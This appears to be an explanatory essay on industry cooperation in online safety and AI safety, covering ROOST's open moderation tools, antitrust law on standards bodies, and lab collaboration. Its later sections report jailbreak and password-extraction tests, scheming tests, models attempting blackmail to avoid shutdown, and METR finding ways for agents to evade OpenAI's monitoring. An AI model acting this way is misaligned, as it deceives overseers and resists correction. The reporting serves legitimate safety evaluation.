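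The idea came partly from a bad experience at Discord. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that Discord and other companies paid a startup called Smyte to scan their users' posts for spam and abuse. Twitter bought Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord had to build its own system, although Snap, Reddit and others had already built much the same thing privately. Engineers told ROOST's founders that they had written the same tools from scratch at one employer after another.

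Large companies can afford this duplication, but small ones often have to choose between expensive commercial software and almost nothing. ROOST offered to make the tools and let each platform write its own rules about what users may post. Meta, Reddit and Snap did not join.

Discord donated Osprey, its software for investigating abuse, to ROOST. In July 2025 ROOST bought the technology of Cove, a startup that sold moderation software to companies such as Notion. ROOST spent several months rebuilding the software so that customers could run it on their own machines, and renamed it Coop.

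### One reported message, from rule to report

Suppose a stranger on a small chat app sends a teenager a threatening message with an image attached, and the teenager reports it.

Osprey, a rules engine, may already have detected the stranger's account. It checks each event on a platform against rules written by the safety team, which can use details such as IP addresses, links and the digital fingerprints of images. One rule might suspend any account less than a day old that has messaged 40 strangers. That rule would not have caught this account if it had messaged only 10. After the report, an investigator can search Osprey for other accounts with the same wording or IP address and write a better rule.

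The chat app could then run a model from the ROOST Model Community to label the message as sexual extortion. The community collects open safety models and helps companies use them. It started with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a policy that the user supplies, and has since added models from Roblox, Mistral, Zentropi and Musubi.

Coop manages the human review. It puts the report in a queue for child safety cases and shows a reviewer the message and the sender's history. It also compares the image's fingerprint with lists of known abuse images. The reviewer bans the sender, and Coop records the decision. If the image shows child sexual abuse, Coop sends a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives the reports that US law requires from online companies.

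In June 2026 Osprey and Coop still worked separately, according to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, so the ban would not improve Osprey's rules unless somebody at the company changed them. ROOST was working on a connection that would show reviewers what Osprey had flagged and send their decisions back to Osprey.

### Releases and adopters

ROOST released Osprey 1.0 in early 2026 and the first public version of Coop in February. Coop 1.0 followed in June, with simpler installation and better reporting to NCMEC, and Osprey 1.1.0 came out later in the year. By November, more than 50 people had contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026).

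Discord, Bluesky and Matrix use Osprey. Blaede and Bertucio reported in *Stop Reinventing in Isolation* that at Bluesky it processed over 45 million events a day and took more than 100,000 automatic actions against accounts or posts, or about one action for every 450 events. Shen had given a much higher figure in *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*, hundreds of millions of events a day at "organizations like Bluesky". That figure may include Discord, which is far larger than Bluesky.

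The most detailed account of Coop in use concerns Kyodo, a messaging app with six reviewers. Before adopting Coop, Kyodo filed every NCMEC report by hand and had a growing backlog of cases. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) puts the cost of running Coop at $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives. Kyodo reviewed roughly 5,600 cases in one week. At that rate, its servers cost about one cent per case, though the reviewers' time must cost far more. In under two weeks, Kyodo sent NCMEC 19 reports about threats that ROOST believes Kyodo would otherwise have missed.

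These figures come from ROOST and describe a satisfied user, and nobody independent appears to have checked them. ROOST also quotes an unnamed company, with tens of millions of users, that estimates a 95% saving. The company's old software must have been very expensive, and a firm that had to hire engineers to run Coop would save less.

Kyodo also has less control over its data than ROOST suggests. ROOST's diagram of Kyodo's systems shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's hosted moderation service, although ROOST states that all the data Kyodo uses for safety stays in Kyodo's own systems. A company that wanted to keep every message private would have to replace OpenAI's service with a downloaded classifier.

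### Staff and money

In November 2026, ROOST had at least seven staff, including a president, a chief technology officer and product managers. It also pays for some outside engineering. The original $27 million would cover about $6.75 million a year until early 2029 if spent evenly over four years. ROOST's announcements do not report what it has spent or how much each donor gave. Separate philanthropic donations paid for Cove's technology, at an undisclosed price.

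ROOST has to report its total income and expenses on its tax returns. But like Meridian Labs, it is a charity and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly, so the returns may not show whether it could survive losing funding from Google or OpenAI.

### Who decides what ROOST builds

Camille François, ROOST's president, wrote in *Launching ROOST* that the nonprofit is "not a corporate membership organization". Companies do not buy votes, but their employees hold several of the important positions.

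In June 2026 the board had ten directors, according to ROOST's *Meet Our Team*. Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation co-chaired it. Another director led child safety work at Google. Most of the others came from outside the founding companies, including the president of Mozilla and Taiwan's former digital minister. ROOST later added three directors, among them the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

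The board appoints members of a technical design committee to 18-month terms. In June, four of the committee's eight members worked at ROOST's partners, one each at Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and GitHub. The Roblox engineer co-chaired the committee with ROOST's chief technology officer, who previously ran Anthropic's safeguards team.

ROOST's *Project Roles* divides the work between the committee and each project's maintainers. The committee sets the overall direction. The maintainers decide which code to accept, and the committee can break a tie. Anyone who dislikes the result can copy the code and develop it separately, which gives ROOST a reason to listen to objections.

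Ordinary users can join public working groups on Coop and Osprey, which meet every two weeks. ROOST's *Meeting Guidelines* recommend posting an agenda at least 24 hours before each meeting and publishing notes afterwards. The notes follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what somebody said but not identify the speaker. This encourages frank discussion, but it could make it harder for a company in an antitrust case to prove that its engineer had stayed silent.

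Neither of these documents mentions antitrust law, though other organisations in similar positions have published detailed policies on it. The Trust & Safety Professional Association, whose members moderate content for a living, forbids them to discuss prices, output or strategic plans with competitors, and tells them to leave a meeting if such a discussion continues. It also says its corporate supporters have no role in governance. LF Europe, the Linux Foundation's European arm, warns of the risks when competitors meet and opens technical participation to everyone. ROOST may have a private policy, but publishing one would take little effort and would let volunteers know when to end a discussion.

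### When a separate organisation still counts as its members

Section 1 does not cover the decisions of a single organisation, but it might cover ROOST's, even though ROOST is legally separate from its donors. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a jointly controlled company's licensing decisions were those of a single organisation. The league's 32 teams licensed their logos through the company, which gave Reebok the exclusive right to put them on hats. A hat maker that had lost its licence sued. The Court held that the decision was concerted action because the teams were still "independent centers of decisionmaking" that could have competed to license their logos. It sent the case back for a lower court to apply the rule of reason.

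ROOST is less exposed to a claim of concerted action than the league's company, since its founding companies do not control the board. When ROOST's own engineers fix a bug, they are not carrying out an agreement between Google and OpenAI. But when employees of Roblox, Discord and OpenAI jointly choose a roadmap, a plaintiff could reasonably call that concerted action. The legal question therefore remains even with a nonprofit, but it depends on what the companies' employees decide in meetings rather than on the companies' contracts.

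Discord's donation of Osprey is close to a unilateral open release. Discord gave up exclusive use of its own software and did not restrict anyone else's. It presumably lost little, because users don't choose a chat service for its rules engine.

Paying for maintenance is also fairly safe, for the same reason as sharing the cost of a test suite. Platformer reported that ROOST's partners had agreed to use its tools and contribute code. That would be a problem if they had also promised to use nothing else, because companies that sell moderation software would lose some of their largest potential customers at once. There is no public evidence of such a promise. Cinder, which sells this kind of software, is a partner and plans to use ROOST's code in its products.

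Choosing a roadmap brings competitors into regular contact, though most of what they discuss is harmless. For example, ROOST planned a "shadow mode" for 2026 that lets a platform see what a new Osprey rule would have blocked before switching it on. Discord's engineer can explain why this is useful without revealing anything about Discord's business. The conversation becomes riskier if the engineer adds that Discord needs it by March because it is about to launch a service for children. The committee could also harm an outsider by refusing to let a rival vendor's detector connect to Coop, though the vendor could publish a modified copy of Coop that included the connection.

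Agreeing on moderation rules would be much more dangerous. If Discord and Roblox agreed to ban the same jokes, they would restrain competition much as labs would by agreeing on a classifier threshold. ROOST mostly avoids this by providing tools without rules. But the distinction between tools and rules is becoming less clear, because Shen's roadmap also includes sample policies for particular harms, starting with terrorism and violent extremism. The risk would come from committee members telling one another that their employers would all adopt a sample policy, as it would with a classifier's default settings.

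Lists of image fingerprints raise the same issue less obviously. Every company has to remove child sexual abuse images, so sharing fingerprints of them hardly limits competition. But deciding whether a video glorifies terrorism or reports on it takes judgement, and if every platform automatically deletes whatever is on a common list, whoever maintains the list makes that judgement for all of them. The legal scholar evelyn douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that this kind of cooperation gives a few large companies power over public speech without making anyone clearly accountable.

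### How standards bodies have ended up in court

In the boiler case, *Hydrolevel*, the Supreme Court held a nonprofit liable because volunteers had misused its authority to hurt a competitor. The Court reasoned that an organisation will supervise its volunteers more carefully if it can be sued for their conduct. ROOST treats contributors as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, which is sensible for an open-source project but may not help much in court. If a maintainer used ROOST's name to mislead a vendor's customers, the vendor could sue ROOST under *Hydrolevel*, and could also sue the maintainer's employer if the maintainer had acted on its behalf.

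In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), companies misused a standards body while following its rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code that many US states and cities adopt as law. The code already allowed steel tubing around electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic tubing and asked the association to approve it too. An expert panel recommended approval, subject to a vote at the annual meeting.

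Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic tubing, and paid their expenses. The proposal lost by four votes. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which the law tripled. Allied Tube, the largest steel tubing producer, argued that *Noerr* protected it because the vote was an attempt to influence legislation. The Supreme Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. The Court accepted that private standards can help competition, but only if the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing them.

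Packing a meeting would be less effective at ROOST, because its board chooses the design committee and no law requires builders of online services to use Coop. The case is still a warning to ROOST's donors. If Google and OpenAI got a competitor's classifier excluded because it took customers from their own, they would be the obvious defendants, and it would not help them that ROOST had followed its procedures.

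Congress responded to some of these risks in the 2004 amendment to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The amendment extends the Act's main protections to a standards body's work on voluntary standards. These protections are review under the rule of reason and, after notification, a limit of single damages. To qualify, the body must use open and balanced procedures that provide for due process, appeals and consensus.

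The companies on its committees do not get the same protection. A competitor that helps write a standard and stands to gain from it can still owe treble damages, even if the standards body does not, so the amendment would not have protected Allied Tube.

ROOST would have difficulty using the 2004 rules. Its meetings are open and its maintainers aim for "rough consensus", but its published rules contain no formal appeals process. It also mainly writes software rather than standards. The older provisions for joint research and production fit it better, and they also protect the participating companies. The R Consortium, which supports a programming language for statistics, has filed notices under them. ROOST has not announced a filing.

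European law applies to these organisations more directly, because the EU's ban covers "decisions by associations" as well as agreements between companies. It leaves somewhat more room for a safety argument. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Dutch bar to forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably think it necessary to keep lawyers independent. In 2023 the court made clear that this reasoning cannot justify a rule whose object is to restrict competition. An association's minimum safety rule might be lawful in Europe if it were no stricter than necessary, whereas an American court would probably refuse to consider the safety benefit.

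### The advertisers' alliance and the FTC

The dispute over joint content moderation has mostly concerned advertising. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which wrote common definitions of content, such as terrorism and hate speech, that advertisements should not appear beside. Many advertisers left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. In August 2024 Twitter, by then called X, sued the federation and several large advertisers, alleging that they had used GARM to organise a boycott that cost the company billions of dollars.

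The federation closed GARM within days. It denied breaking the law but said the accusations had drained the alliance's resources. In March 2026, 19 months after GARM closed, a federal judge in Texas, Jane Boyle, dismissed the suit because X had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law is meant to prevent.

The Federal Trade Commission has taken a harsher view of such cooperation than Boyle did. In December 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, wrote that platforms that agreed on common censorship policies would in effect be agreeing not to compete on quality. The following February the commission opened a public inquiry into "tech censorship" and asked, among other things, whether collusion had led platforms to limit users' speech. The request for comments was not binding, and by early December 2026 the inquiry appears to have produced neither a report nor a general rule.

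The commission has pursued the theory through individual cases instead. In 2025 it let the advertising company Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not agree with others to direct advertising away from publishers because of their politics. In April 2026 the commission and several states accused three other large agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding on common "brand safety" standards through trade bodies including GARM. The agencies agreed to settle, so no court has ruled on whether the standards were illegal.

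The commission had less success against the advocacy group Media Matters, which had reported that advertisements appeared beside extremist posts on X. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the commission's demand for the group's documents, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's speech. The commission appealed.

A platform that defended its moderation as speech would have a much better defence for its own policy than for one it had agreed on with competitors. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that the First Amendment can protect a platform's choices about which posts to show, but it held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) that publishers have no such "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing".

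ROOST does not tell advertisers where to spend money or platforms what to remove, so the legal theory behind these cases does not fit it well. It also began by addressing child sexual abuse, and few politicians would defend a platform that tolerated it. Its planned policies on extremism are more likely to attract complaints. GARM's closure shows that a small nonprofit can fail long before a court decides whether it did anything wrong. ROOST's largest donors could afford a lawsuit much more easily than ROOST could.

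### Help for small companies, and dependence on large ones

ROOST gives users support that a lab often does not provide when it publishes code. When Kyodo had trouble installing Coop because the documentation was incomplete, volunteers helped it find the errors, and someone fixed one bug within two days. ROOST also arranged a meeting between Kyodo and NCMEC to improve the quality of Kyodo's reports. A lab has little reason to do this for every small company that downloads its classifier.

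The arrangement also protects users from a shutdown like Smyte's. Google could stop funding ROOST and OpenAI could withdraw its staff, but neither could switch off the copies of Coop that companies run themselves. Those copies would gradually become less useful without security fixes, so an open licence gives users time to find another maintainer rather than permanent protection.

The strongest criticism is that donors may influence what ROOST builds, even without giving instructions. Shen reported "repeated pleas" from users for an openly licensed classifier that could detect new images of child sexual abuse. ROOST left the classifier out of its plans, which covered only the parts it was building directly. At the end of the year, François wrote in *ROOST in Review* (2025) that some of the most urgently needed open tools for child safety were still unavailable.

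In November 2026 OpenAI, one of ROOST's founding partners, launched a closed classifier and connected it to Coop. Organisations can apply to use it free of charge, but OpenAI must approve them, and they must be able to review images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop as the only free tool that does both. Small companies therefore get a safeguard they probably could not have built, while OpenAI decides who may use it. Restricting access is reasonable because offenders could use a downloadable version to test which images escape detection. But if OpenAI withdrew the classifier, Coop's users could not keep a copy.

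ROOST now has to judge its donors' products as well as bring the donors together. On 10 November 2026, it announced independent research into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse images. Google and OpenAI, two of its founding partners, make such tools. Rebecca Portnoff, who leads the research, sat on ROOST's design committee and previously led data science at Thorn, a nonprofit that sells a competing detector. She clearly knows the subject, and an expert with no connection to any of the developers would be hard to find. ROOST could answer most doubts about its impartiality by publishing its test methods before it has results, showing the results to every developer at the same time, and disclosing how much each developer gives.

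Meridian Labs, which took over Petri from Anthropic, has a similar problem, but it has fewer visible donors and there is less public information about its governance. ROOST at least names its founding partners, directors and committee members, so critics can see that a Discord executive helps run the board. They can also check ROOST's public roadmap for signs that it favors Discord.

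## The OpenAI–Anthropic cross-evaluation: what publication could not have supplied

ROOST's donors share the cost of software, but none of them has to let a competitor examine its products. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in June and July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on 27 August.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. Customers could already use all six. Zeff (2025) reports in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that OpenAI left out GPT-5 because it had not released it yet.

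The labs tested each other's models through their APIs, the interfaces developers use to send requests to a model. Each lab also switched off some of the safeguards around its own models. A filter that blocks a dangerous request before it reaches the model protects the public, but it also prevents testers from seeing what the model would have done.

### What each lab found

OpenAI's tests covered four subjects. The first was whether a model follows its standing instructions when a user tries to override them. In one test, the instructions contain a password that the model must not reveal. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on the easier version. In a harder case, Opus 4 recognised the trick, decided to keep the password secret, and then quoted it while explaining its decision.

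The second subject was jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the transcripts, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the gap to their automatic grader, which often marked a reply as a failure when the model had politely steered the user towards something harmless. The Claude models were still vulnerable to requests reworded as questions about the past. o4-mini also answered one of these, explaining in detail how restaurant owners used to deceive health inspectors.

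The third was false statements of fact. Without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests. OpenAI's models usually answered, so they got more questions right and more wrong. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

Finally, OpenAI tested for scheming with 13 simulated tasks it had designed with Apollo Research, running each 100 times. In one, an agent promises its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. The two companies' models schemed about equally often. OpenAI had developed the tasks by looking for failures in one of its own smaller models, so one might have expected them to favour Claude.

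Anthropic tested for flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and researchers also built some scenarios by hand. According to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons. All the models would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong enough reason.

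The exercise mostly confirmed what the labs already suspected. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its research priorities, though it valued a few unusual scenarios that its staff had not emphasised. It also cautioned against exact comparisons, because each lab knew its own models better and some tests suited one company's software more than the other's.

### Which parts needed the other lab's consent

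Anyone with an API account can test a competitor's public model. Two months after the cross-evaluation, Anthropic used Petri to compare 14 models from several developers without announcing a partnership with them. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore have made and published many of the 2025 comparisons without asking each other.

Relaxing the safeguards did require consent, since only the company that runs a model can turn off its filters. Testers also needed consent to be sure they were allowed to do the work. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to improve competing products, and a lab that studies how Claude resists jailbreaks could easily use what it learns to train its own model. Shortly after the exercise, Anthropic revoked a different OpenAI team's access for allegedly breaking these terms. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Zeff that the two events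 were unrelated, and Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Still, a tester who depends on a competitor's goodwill can lose access at any time.

Even during the exercise, the labs gave each other only limited access to their models. In some of its tests, Anthropic writes the opening words of a model's reply and lets the model continue, to see whether it produces something harmful. OpenAI's API does not let outsiders do this. An API also returns a model's output without its weights or internal activations, so neither lab could use it to look for signs of deception inside the other's models, as interpretability researchers do with open models.

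Neither lab gave the other an unreleased model. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this a potential shortfall of the exercise and hopes that clearer law would allow labs to collaborate more deeply. The exercise carried little antitrust risk because each lab remained free to release whatever it liked, regardless of the results.

### Seven forms of collaboration

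Felstead lists seven ways labs could collaborate. The list is useful for checking how many of these produce a coordination good, meaning a safety benefit that no lab can provide alone.

Labs can cooperate by exchanging alignment methods, ways of measuring safety and good practices. Publication does this at least as well as a private agreement, and reaches far more people. Labs can also create models together for use in safety tests. They might do this better jointly, but one lab can train such a model alone and publish the weights, much as Google did with the components of Gemma Scope.

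The other five are testing one another's models, sharing incidents, pooling computing power, setting standards and pausing development. They are harder to replace, as are reciprocal commitments, which Felstead discusses separately.

### Access to unreleased models

Examining a competitor's next model requires both a test and access to the model, and a lab that publishes a test provides only the test. The competitor can run it privately and fix what it finds, but outsiders then have to rely on whatever the competitor reports. A tester who controls the token budget and the grader can make a model look safer than it is.

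Outside testers' access to a model matters most before release. Suppose a model has a flaw that takes six weeks to fix. If an outside tester finds the flaw two months before launch, the developer can fix it without delaying the launch. If the tester can start only at launch and takes a month to find the flaw, the public uses the flawed model for ten weeks.

Labs have good commercial reasons to refuse to let competitors test their unreleased models. A competitor that tests an unreleased model learns how capable it is and roughly when it will go on sale, and can adjust its own plans. This is also the kind of information antitrust lawyers least want competitors to exchange. A joint venture could limit the risk by giving access only to a few safety researchers who must not discuss the model with colleagues, but using a neutral tester avoids most of the problem.

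### Warnings about threats and incidents

The labs exchange private warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. By June 2026, the Forum had allocated more than $10 million in funding.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement on sharing information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information they may share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, such as evidence that somebody is trying to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum spent about a year defining this scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

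Publication can supply part of this benefit, because many warnings become safe to publish once developers have had time to respond. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum made sure researchers at other member companies heard about them. A lab can tell its competitors first, give them two weeks to repair their filters, and then publish.

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive its warnings, so SpaceXAI and hundreds of smaller developers do not, even if the same jailbreak works on their models. Sharing is also voluntary. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and the members' agreement covers only the first, so a member can apparently keep an embarrassing accident to itself. Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works, so outsiders can't judge how often members use it.

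Some warnings never become safe to publish. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, or unauthorised training on their models' outputs.

Suppose a developer wants 300,000 answers to difficult programming questions. It opens 1,000 accounts at each of three labs and sends 100 questions from each account. No single account looks unusual. When the labs compare their records, they find that all 3,000 accounts use the same obscure payment company and that their prompts share an odd phrase. The labs can now close the accounts and watch for new ones. Secrecy matters here because a developer who read about the discovery could change the phrase and the payment company in an afternoon, instead of having to guess how the labs found the accounts.

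Publication would help the attacker more than the defenders here, because the defence depends on a clue that is easy to change. Publishing a classifier is less of a problem, since most of the people it stops don't try to evade it.

The exchange on distillation is partly commercial. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) describes the companies' worry that imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security, but the imitations also threaten their revenue. The exchange also raises an antitrust problem. If three labs share a list of suspicious customers and all refuse to serve them, a startup listed by mistake loses three of its best suppliers at once and may call the refusals a boycott. The members' caution, which Chris Meserole described in his testimony, is understandable. A bill now before Congress would give some of these exchanges legal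 protection.

### Why a published test gives no assurance about rivals

A reciprocal commitment is a promise that one lab makes in return for another's, so a lab can't create one by publishing only its own promise.

OpenAI's Charter promises nearly as much as one lab can promise alone. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to accept its help, and the Charter expects individual agreements to settle the details. Those agreements could violate Section 1. The Charter also doesn't define which projects are safety-conscious enough, so no competitor can count on this help.

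The lack of assurance matters even when everyone has the same test and believes the result. Suppose lab A publishes a good test for sabotage, and both A and its competitor B find that their new models fail it. Each can fix its model or release it unfixed. A fix costs $10 million. If only one lab delays its release to make the fix, it loses $30 million of business to the other. Each flawed model on the market also costs both labs an expected $25 million, because an accident with either would lead to lawsuits, lost customers and hasty regulation for the whole industry. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with A's first.

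| | B fixes its model | B releases it as it is |
|---|---|---|
| **A fixes its model** | −10, −10 | −65, +5 |
| **A releases it as it is** | +5, −65 | −50, −50 |

If B fixes its model, A loses $10 million by fixing its own but gains $5 million by releasing. If B releases, A loses $65 million by fixing and $50 million by releasing. Either way, A is $15 million better off releasing, and so is B. Both therefore release and lose $50 million each, although they would have lost only $10 million each if both had fixed their models.

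This is the "race to the bottom" that Askell and colleagues described in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Felstead cites. The labs learned from the published test that their models were flawed, but publishing it did not change what either lab gains by releasing first.

With these numbers, publication could be enough if releasing a model that had failed the test cost a lab more than $15 million in lost customers or higher insurance premiums. Each lab would then do better to fix its model whatever the other did, so neither would need a promise from its competitor. But customers and insurers can react only if they learn that the model failed, and a lab that runs a published test in private doesn't have to publish its score. A test that outsiders can run on the finished product, or a score from a tester the lab doesn't control, is therefore much more useful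 than a test that only the lab can run.

Labs also compete repeatedly, so a lab may accept a loss today if it expects its competitor to copy its behaviour next time. Cautious behaviour can then spread without any agreement. This is plausible in an industry with only a handful of leading companies, but least likely when a lab believes the next model will decide who wins, because later rounds may then not be worth waiting for.

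### Common thresholds

A threshold is the result at which a lab must act, such as by adding safeguards or postponing a release. One lab can publish its threshold and its reasons as a proposal, which can become a de facto standard if others copy it, as Inspect did. But Inspect spread because it saved its users work, while a strict threshold costs labs money. Any lab that adopts one can also loosen it when a competitor releases a stronger model.

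OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for safety thresholds shared across labs that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026). The company later wrote that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough" and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

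In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The labs first wanted federal oversight. They now intend to go ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

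The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring without government involvement. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules. A lab could presumably leave the new authority, or never join. Government supervision also affects antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private wires to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this violated the Sherman Act, and noted that the commission had no power to review the decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the commission actively supervised them. An unsupervised AI authority that told its members which models they could sell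 would be much closer to the exchange's position in *Silver*.

### Pooled computing power

Felstead suggests that labs could share computing power for safety work, which would allow larger tests and help smaller labs that cannot afford them. Publication can share the results of using that computing power, as Gemma Scope did for universities, but not the computing power itself.

This works for a result that stays useful for years and suits many users. It doesn't help a small lab that needs to test its own new model next month, because nobody can do that computation in advance. That lab could rent the chips if somebody gave it the money, so a common fund can do much of what a shared computing centre would do. Competitors can pay into the fund without learning anything about one another's models. The legal problem is also fairly small, since a project to share the cost of testing fits the National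 Cooperative Research and Production Act.

### Agreed pacing

Labs cannot agree on a pace of development through publication, because a lab that publishes its intention to slow down tells its competitors when they can overtake it.

The most detailed plan is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead analyses. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. Other developers are notified and also stop work on similar models. They investigate what the model can do and add safety precautions, and everyone resumes only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

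During the pause, the developers must also withhold related research, because describing how the dangerous capability arose could help someone outside the scheme reproduce it. Open publication therefore conflicts with this part of the plan, and it cannot replace the other parts.

The plan gives each lab a reason to believe that its competitors will bear the same burden, which the payoff table lacks. It would also expose the labs to lawsuits like *Buist v. Anthropic*.

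### Government institutes as testers

Labs can get some of these benefits without an agreement between them if each makes a separate agreement with a third party, such as a government. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The labs did not give each other this pre-release access in their 2025 cross-evaluation.

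A government tester can also combine this access with published tools. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how the UK institute built a more realistic test on top of Petri, in which the model works as a coding agent inside a simulated AI company. Anthropic saved the institute work by publishing Petri, but the institute still needs a developer's permission to run the test on a model that isn't public.

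OpenAI thought such institutes could also provide common testing software to make future cross-evaluations easier. An institute that tests every lab's model the same way also produces a fairer comparison than two labs testing each other.

But the arrangements are voluntary, and the institutes cannot order a lab to hold back a model. They also cannot freely tell lab B what they discovered about lab A, because A would show them less and the institutes could become a hub between the two. An institute can still warn every developer about a type of jailbreak without naming the model on which the jailbreak first worked, which preserves much of the safety benefit.

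### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 both labs gave outsiders more access than an API provides. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

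This went well beyond OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which a year earlier had emphasized having outside experts check claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An embedded evaluator can also check how the company itself behaves.

METR's earlier work shows how much inside access can matter. METR (October 2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported on a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since started monitoring all such runs for its most capable models. Anthropic could never have discovered the monitoring gap through OpenAI's API, and no published tool would have revealed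 it.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. It tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Embedded evaluators could also change the payoffs for labs. If METR reported that a lab had released a model after it failed a serious test, customers and insurers could respond, and the lab might lose more than it gained by releasing early. OpenAI's right to request delays in publication matters because a report that comes out three months after a launch has much less effect on the decision to launch.

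However, the evaluators can't bind the labs to each other. They work inside a company at its invitation, so a lab that wanted to avoid scrutiny could decline to invite anyone. The announcements cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. METR now works inside both and is well placed to notice when one has solved a problem the other still has. It would have to keep the first lab's secrets, so it could probably recommend a general improvement to the second but not share the details.

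### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported the accord's first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

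The accord supplies some of the reciprocity that publication lacks, because each company knows that five others have accepted the same deadline. Each made its commitment to the government, so none had to negotiate with a competitor. The accord also includes SpaceX and Nvidia, which don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

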